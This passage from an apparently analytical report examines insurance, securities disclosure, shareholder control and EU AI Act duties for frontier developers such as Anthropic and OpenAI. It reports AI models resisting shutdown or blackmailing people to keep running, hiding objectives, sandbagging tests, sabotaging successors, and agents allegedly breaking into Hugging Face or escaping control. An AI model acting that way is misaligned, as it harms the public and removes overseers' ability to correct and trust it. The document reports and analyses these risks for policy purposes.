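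These filings show only part of the market. Specialist insurers often don't have to file their policy wording, so their exclusions are mostly private. A company as large and unusual as OpenAI probably buys much of its cover from these insurers.

### Policies that promise to pay

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly includes AI losses. Limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS.

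The products differ in what they insure. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, backs companies that guarantee their customers a certain level of accuracy from a model, and pays if the model falls short. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, covers liability for a model's errors and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, which also runs the AIUC-1 standard, offers $50 million in cover for failures by AI agents. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells small businesses a policy for cases such as water damage caused by a chatbot-written installation guide.

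Their terms can be a poor fit for frontier models. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. That would leave out an experimental model or one that finishes training halfway through the year. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes in the S-1 for its share sale that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so an insurer could argue that such an exclusion applies to every model Anthropic makes. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, declines to cover any risks from large language models.

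Low policy limits are the larger problem. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability, and would have paid 3% of Anthropic's copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from talk of a shortage, but his account is consistent with the published limits.

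Insurers have money available for AI in general. Aon calls data centres the industry's "biggest ever opportunity", because a building full of chips is a familiar risk with a known maximum loss. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He is more worried that a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at many companies at once. An insurer that covered both OpenAI and many of its customers could have to pay all of them for the same mistake.

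### What a count of 26 products found

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat, including false answers, data poisoning and rogue agents, with 26 insurance items: 14 products that promise AI cover, six traditional types of policy and six exclusions. Most of the threats came from catalogues that security specialists use.

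That produced 1,430 combinations. Three people separately coded each one from public material, using language models to help find sources, and discussed any disagreements. They coded 243 combinations as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The other 969 had no relevant public position. Covered combinations made up 53% of those with a position.

Leung and colleagues call their coverage figure an upper bound because the study counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it, even though the policy itself might not pay. AIUC has the highest count, 44 of the 55 threats, largely because its public descriptions are broad. The count also gives a promise worth $2 million the same weight as one worth $50 million. The study treats exclusions more cautiously, counting only threats that the public wording directly captures, so the Verisk column has only three excluded threats, while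 Berkley's absolute exclusion has 39.

Leung and colleagues find that insurers are specialising in individual threats. Munich Re concentrates on models whose accuracy declines over time, while others focus on false answers, copyright or deepfakes. No product covers the combined losses when one developer's model fails at many businesses at once. The researchers regard this as the only new insurability problem on their list.

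The study has no data on claims because no one has published any for the new products. A companion paper compared the 55 threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents and found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products cover declining accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Insurers may prefer to cover threats that are easy to measure over those that cause more harm, which is a bad sign for cover against catastrophic risks.

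Most of the threats also concern AI that a business already uses. The study therefore provides little information about whether a developer could insure its internal tests, or its liability if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cover

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. That is six times the largest limits on the open market, but a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors who sued it. The figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

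Both companies were considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by then, and one idea was to set some of it aside as self-insurance. A company can also self-insure through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that it owns. Trout wants to bar developers from using captives for compulsory cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* recommends them to ordinary businesses whose policies no longer cover AI.

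Self-insurance isn't necessarily bad for safety, because it avoids the moral hazard that insurance creates. But it also leaves the developer without an outside inspector, and it doesn't cover victims' losses beyond the money set aside.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement. The company's S-1 also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and indemnities (promises to pay someone else's losses) with no upper limit. Developers already offer customers some protection against copyright claims over a model's output. If insurers exclude AI from those customers' policies, more customers will ask developers for indemnities, and developers could end up bearing the risks that insurers refuse.

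Anthropic says in its S-1 that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to the passage in National Law Review. It also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all".

This warning is more believable than most because insurers and brokers describe the same shortage. However, companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic does not estimate either the harm or the insurance industry's capacity. Anthropic is also admitting that it could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards.

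### Has an insurer changed a developer's safety work?

There is no documented case of an insurer requiring a frontier developer to change a catastrophic-risk practice. Brokers and insurers told the Journal only that insurance has the "potential" to impose guardrails. Policies are confidential, so an insurer could have demanded better containment from OpenAI without the public learning of it. But an expensive demand is unlikely because the insurer would save so little. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that owed at most $50 million would save an expected $25,000 a year from the $400 million precaution.

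Underwriters now want records of bias tests, evaluation results and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and limits), according to an interviewer's question in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). A developer's evaluation results could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has reported an insurer refusing cover because of them. Insurers' questions to deployers are more often about staff training, access to data and protection against deepfake fraud. An industry adviser says in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that even these questions are not yet standard.

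Insurers also run simulations to estimate how often a model makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times calls a "de facto audit". Developers can use the policy to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the model. This reassurance is partial, because the insurer can lose only up to the policy limit, and a test of everyday errors won't show whether a model can escape its test environment.

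The closest link between insurance and catastrophic risk so far is a suggestion from David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force. He pointed out that when a company reports a safety problem internally under the September accord, an insurer could in some cases use the report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers. Executives who ignored the problem might then have to pay damages themselves. This risk could give directors a reason to follow the voluntary accord even when the company can afford to pay, but it could also discourage written warnings, as discovery can.

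## Investors, risk disclosures and shareholder votes

Insurers question developers in private, but anyone can read an S-1, the filing that precedes a public share sale, and share buyers can sue if it is false. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and completed the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record less than four weeks later.

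### What a company must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires an S-1 to discuss the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. Under TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. When an event may never happen, judges follow Basic v. Levinson (1988) and weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company.

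Developers have to disclose a risk of harm to third parties only if that harm would cost shareholders money. A catastrophe would probably ruin the developer responsible, so a careful lawyer will disclose that risk.

SEC staff read a draft of a company's registration statement before it is published. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. It amended the draft five times before publication, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The staff can ask a company to support its claims or to say more about a risk, but they have no authority over how it tests its models.

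Buyers have two main ways to sue. One is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the registration statement and facts wrongly left out of it. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly. Damages cannot exceed what the public paid. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion if the banks use their full option to sell extra shares, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

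In Slack v. Pirani (2023), the Supreme Court limited Section 11 to buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that existing holders can sell about 3.6 billion Anthropic shares before the main restrictions on them end, compared with 980 million in the offering, and that employees could sell some on the first day. Many people who bought on the Nasdaq may therefore be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

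Investors' other route is to sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also covers what a company says after it lists. They must prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that omitting a fact can break the rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that describes in detail how it contains its agents therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that barely mentions it.

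### Why a warning can take the place of a precaution

Courts usually reject investors' suits over a risk that the company clearly disclosed, under what lawyers call the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders of Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino because the prospectus had warned them that the casino might not earn enough to repay its debts. An AI developer can add a paragraph about AI agents escaping containment for the price of an hour's legal work, and that paragraph protects the company against shareholder suits even if the company does not improve its containment.

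The protection fails if a company describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Google found in 2018 that a software fault had exposed users' private data, but its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Anthropic had to update its warnings as its research sped up. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which models improve. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that on 2 November the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors it had concluded that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall progress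 and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its development accelerated and that it might miss such a change again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch. A safety regulator would want this kind of information.

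It is harder to tell how much securities law contributed to the disclosure, because Anthropic's safety policy and California's SB 53 also encourage it. National Law Review notes that not every change to an S-1 comes from an SEC comment. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before publishing its letters to the company, so the public may learn in mid-December or later whether a comment prompted the disclosure. Either way, securities law required Anthropic to describe the acceleration accurately but did not require the company to slow it down.

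A company's warnings can also hurt it outside securities law. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can help plaintiffs win punitive damages. Lawyers therefore have reason to disclose a risk but describe it as vaguely as they can.

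### What Anthropic disclosed

The risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI and listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of candour, though some of its contents are much more unusual.

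Anthropic warns that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also concedes that models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

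Other warnings concern research done by AI. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Anthropic also warns that AI could advance faster than the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

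Anthropic warns investors that a dispute with the government over its safety restrictions could drive customers away, however the litigation ends. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

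Anthropic says its own business could suffer if a serious incident at any frontier developer led to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses." Its shareholders therefore have some interest in the safety of OpenAI and Google too, though the warning also lets Anthropic present a safety law as one of the risks to its business.

Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders in its S-1 that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the filing makes those dangers sound too ordinary. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on models that improve their successors, and the company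 expects to lose to its competitors without them.

His complaint about tone is persuasive. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A buyer would be unlikely to infer odds that high from a statement that AI "could pose" existential risks. But the S-1 does disclose the business plan that worries Mowshowitz, along with the warning that such research could get out of hand.

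Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's S-1 covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks. One is that workers lose skills by relying on AI, which he says the S-1 never mentions. Many of his examples have little to do with catastrophic risk, but a Public Risk Statement could also cover dangerous-capability tests and escaped agents.

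Outside researchers at METR produced something closer to what both critics want. They spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably much of the reason. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR published this before the listing, but that Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. The estimate is still more useful to readers than a warning that progress might be rapid. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and no securities rule requires its competitors to do the same.

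Investors cannot yet make that comparison with OpenAI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would publish its S-1 before Anthropic set a price, but OpenAI had apparently not done so by 4 December. Alphabet and Meta have been public for years and report to investors regularly, but AI is only one part of their business.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic, but outsiders cannot take control of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

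| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |

The members of Anthropic's Trust have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They choose four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the other three seats, so public shareholders cannot elect anyone the founders oppose. The founders' control lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

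The Trust has the formal power to appoint a board that would hold back a dangerous model. Mowshowitz doubts that it would, and says the founders and employees can together overrule it. In his view, the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety. No serious dispute has yet tested the arrangement.

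Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, which a pension fund could easily afford.

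Winning such a suit would be much harder, because directors meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some reasonable person could approve. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this law unless they own enough shares. Public benefit status therefore does more to protect a board that gives up profit for safety than to punish one that doesn't. Delaware also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public, but the report doesn't have to be checked by an outsider.

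### What shareholders can do with the information

Shareholders who dislike the risk can sell, but selling takes no money back from Anthropic. A lower share price does make it more expensive for the company to raise more money or pay staff in stock, though it has enough in reserve to wait out a bad year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before adding about $79 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private share sale. Index funds can't easily sell in protest because they have to hold what is in the index. The Tech Portal expects Anthropic to become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days.

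Shareholder votes have achieved little so far. Shareholders at the large technology companies have proposed reports on AI, and although the votes aren't binding, strong support can embarrass a board. About 21% of votes at Microsoft in December 2023 favoured a report on AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals won about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. In December 2024, more than a third of votes at Microsoft supported a report on where the company gets its training data. Only about a tenth of votes at Amazon that year backed a board committee on AI.

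Those figures understate outside support at Meta and Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of Meta's votes. If he voted against the proposal, as the board recommended, then more than 40% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. The proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so outside shareholders could win a majority there.

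Investors wouldn't learn from a report on misinformation or training data whether a company can contain its AI agents. Even modest shareholder proposals may now be harder to get onto a ballot. In November 2025 SEC staff said they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals, which made it easier for boards to exclude them on their own judgement.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a danger central to the business. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. The case is the best precedent for investors who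 want to change how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The settlement's practical effect is less encouraging, because a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

Anthropic's directors have warned of catastrophe at length, so they could hardly claim that they didn't know containment mattered. But plaintiffs in these cases must prove bad faith, so a board that met regularly, read the test results and made a poor decision would probably win.

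Big investors have more influence before they invest than after. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned investment in OpenAI sharply if OpenAI failed to restructure as a more conventional company. The condition was about removing limits on investors' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, not SoftBank, obtained safety commitments in the same restructuring. In November Anthropic sold shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six sell chips or computing services, or help make them, so they would lose orders if Anthropic trained fewer models. None is known to have attached a safety condition.

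### Would shareholders pay for safety?

In the earlier example, a $400 million precaution would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, but the developer's expected damages were too small to justify it. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Most of that value depends on future profits, which victims could not collect but shareholders would lose if a catastrophe destroyed the company. The precaution would save shareholders an expected $550 million a year, so they should want it even if no court would rule against Anthropic.

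This is an advantage of investor pressure over tort law, at least while AI shares are expensive, but it depends on the catastrophe destroying the company. If Anthropic had an even chance of surviving with its value intact, the expected saving would fall to $275 million and the precaution would no longer pay for itself. Shareholders also wouldn't count harm to the public beyond their own losses.

It is harder to persuade shareholders to support holding back a model. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion. Suppose that a three-month delay to a new model cost a tenth of one quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion, and reduced the danger by as much as the precaution. Anthropic has already committed to buying much of its computing, so it would save little by selling less. Shareholders would lose more from the delay than the $550 million they gained from the reduced danger.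 They might therefore support better containment but object to the delay.

An AI catastrophe would also damage the other companies an index fund owns, so in theory the fund's managers should press every developer to slow down. But they compete on low fees and have little reason to pay for an engineer who can judge an AI company's safety tests.

Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure to move quickly. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion that four quarters like the last one would bring in. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the money made it easier to be careful. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems"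 and would not bend to business or political pressure.

He has a point, since Anthropic can afford a pause and the founders can outvote anyone who objects. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors who believed the promise Anthropic made on listing day might sue if the company broke it, though a judge could well decide that the promise was too vague to rely on.

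There is little sign yet that investors penalize unsafe development. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the summer's breaches, so neither had a share price that could fall. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares on 10 November, the same day it disclosed that it had met its research threshold. It then sold the shares at $83, and they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50. Axios had suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status, but if they did, demand from other buyers more than offset the effect. Some buyers may have seen the faster research as good news.

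Other AI shares had swung sharply that month. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS story, links the swings to developers' debts, the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive and fears that Democrats would crack down on AI. The fear of a crackdown suggests that a safety incident could hurt share prices indirectly, by making regulation more likely. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in one day in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement, but investors were worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI, so the loss, if anything, gave Google a reason to move faster.

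### When disclosure has changed conduct

Disclosure has sometimes made companies safer. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues found that citations for safety violations fell by about 11% after the requirement began, and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners didn't have to report. The government had already published the same records online, so reporting them to investors seems to have improved safety by itself.

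Pollution figures had a similar effect. In 1989 the US government began publishing how much toxic waste individual factories released. James Hamilton found that the companies involved lost an average of about $4 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than their competitors did. But the companies estimated their own releases, so some of the reported cuts may not have been real.

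In both cases investors received specific figures that they could compare across companies and over time, which ninety-three pages of warnings don't provide. The mining figures also came from government inspectors, who had visited the mines and recorded the violations before investors saw them. No federal inspector does this at a frontier developer, and California needed its own investigation to count OpenAI's losses of control.

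The SEC could require developers to report every quarter how many of their AI agents escaped. It would have to choose the measure carefully, because companies can improve a published number in harmful ways. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals chose healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. A developer could reduce its count of escaped agents by testing them less often or monitoring them less closely.

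## What EU law requires of US frontier developers

Unlike American securities law, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to do safety work as well as describe it. They must test their most capable models, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The Act applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, because they sell their models in Europe.

### Why the Act applies in California

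The Act's duties apply to any company, wherever it is based, that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model there through a website, a phone app, a cloud service or a free download counts as putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

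A developer can also come under the Act through its customers. Suppose a start-up in Texas builds an app on one of OpenAI's models and sells it in France. The Commission would hold OpenAI responsible for the model unless OpenAI had clearly ruled out the model's use in Europe. If it had, the start-up would take on the duties instead. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

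It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission considers a model's "lifecycle" to begin at the start of its main training run, so the duties for a model that Europeans will eventually use begin long before its release.

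The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it sells. Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, so an unreleased version that helped build the next Claude might qualify. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that an exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover the most powerful models. Even so, a developer could train a model only for research, never offer it to Europeans, and argue that the Act doesn't apply.

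### Which models count, and how a developer can object

The Act's main safety duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. In early 2025 the European Commission put the cost of such training in the tens of millions and said only a handful of companies were developing these models. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold, which the Commission can adjust without a new law.

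*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run starts.

When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as test scores showing that the model is well behind the leading models. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has risks that need continued management. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

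Objecting might work for a company that used a lot of computing power to build a mediocre model. It has almost no chance of working for OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model, because the legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer may then ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

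### The duties in the Act itself

*Article 53* (European Commission edition) applies to general-purpose models of every size. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Little of this concerns catastrophic risk, though the documentation must include the results of the developer's tests.

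The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise while the model is still in development;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

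These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

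### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is binding but brief. For instance, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining "adequate". The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help developers comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers each of the catastrophic-risk practices to some degree.

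#### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

A company starts by writing a safety framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must include the company's forecast of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. The company reviews the framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on it.

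Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or critical infrastructure, and work out how each could happen.

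The company then decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. A tier for biological risk might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. No American court has yet ordered anything similar. But the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the model exceeds that limit. A developer eager to release a model can set a generous limit, as long as it can justify it to the AI Office.

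#### Tests and outside evaluators

The Code's strictest requirements concern testing for dangerous capabilities. Testers must get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses may still contain detailed knowledge of them. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough for most tests.

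Qualified outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. This exception is useful for smaller models but should seldom apply to a company's most capable one. A company can also go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

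After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

Developers therefore have some obligation under the Code to allow outside evaluation, but it has limits. The company chooses the evaluators who test the model before release, and they can't block the release. The Commission also said in 2025 that it would make allowances because the evaluation industry was still young.

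#### Safeguards, security and containment

Safeguards against misuse must withstand determined attempts to get around them. The Code suggests methods such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring conversations and giving only vetted users access at first. None of these is compulsory, so a company can choose others that work equally well.

The rules on protecting model weights are more specific. Developers must keep a register of every copy, encrypt the files, limit who can access them and check the backgrounds of staff who can. They must defend against thieves roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including the models themselves.

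A hostile state could spend far more than €1 million. Developers have to consider "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence agencies, but the Code sets no standard for stopping them. The security commitment also doesn't cover models less capable than one anyone can already download.

The Code gives developers much less guidance on sealing a test environment than on encrypting a file. Developers are to run models inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying its own weights to the outside, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do. A developer should still address break-ins like theirs as part of loss of control.

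#### Reports to the AI Office

Before release, the company writes a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and how the company tested the model. The report includes the results of every relevant test and at least five random samples of what the model did in each. It also describes how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models and what improvements the company plans over the next six months. The company must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

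This is much more useful to a regulator than 93 pages of risk factors. But the company doesn't have to deliver it until the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the company supplies a shorter interim report. The Code doesn't require the company to delay the release while officials read it. A company can also redact whatever its own country's national security laws require. Because the US government keeps its testing framework secret, American officials might be able to keep some results from the AI Office.

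Serious incidents have separate deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model directly or indirectly caused | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

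The company must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this system gives regulators "real-time visibility". That overstates it, because the deadlines start only when the company notices, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

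In the Hugging Face breach, the duty to report promptly did little to make up for poor monitoring. The five-day reporting period would have run from 20 July at the latest, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. OpenAI told the public a day later, so it could have met the deadline easily. But the attack had begun nine days before OpenAI made that link, allegedly without the company noticing.

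OpenAI could also dispute whether the breach was reportable. The Commission's guidelines refer to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might mean attacks on a developer more than attacks by its model. The Code's wording fits the Hugging Face case better, because it covers breaches that result from a model's involvement.

Developers don't have to report a near miss as an incident, though they would have to update the model report if it were bad enough. Many of the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges might therefore never have been reported to the AI Office as incidents. The Code also doesn't require a company to tell the victims, who may need the warning more urgently than the regulator does.

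### Who signed, and what signing changes

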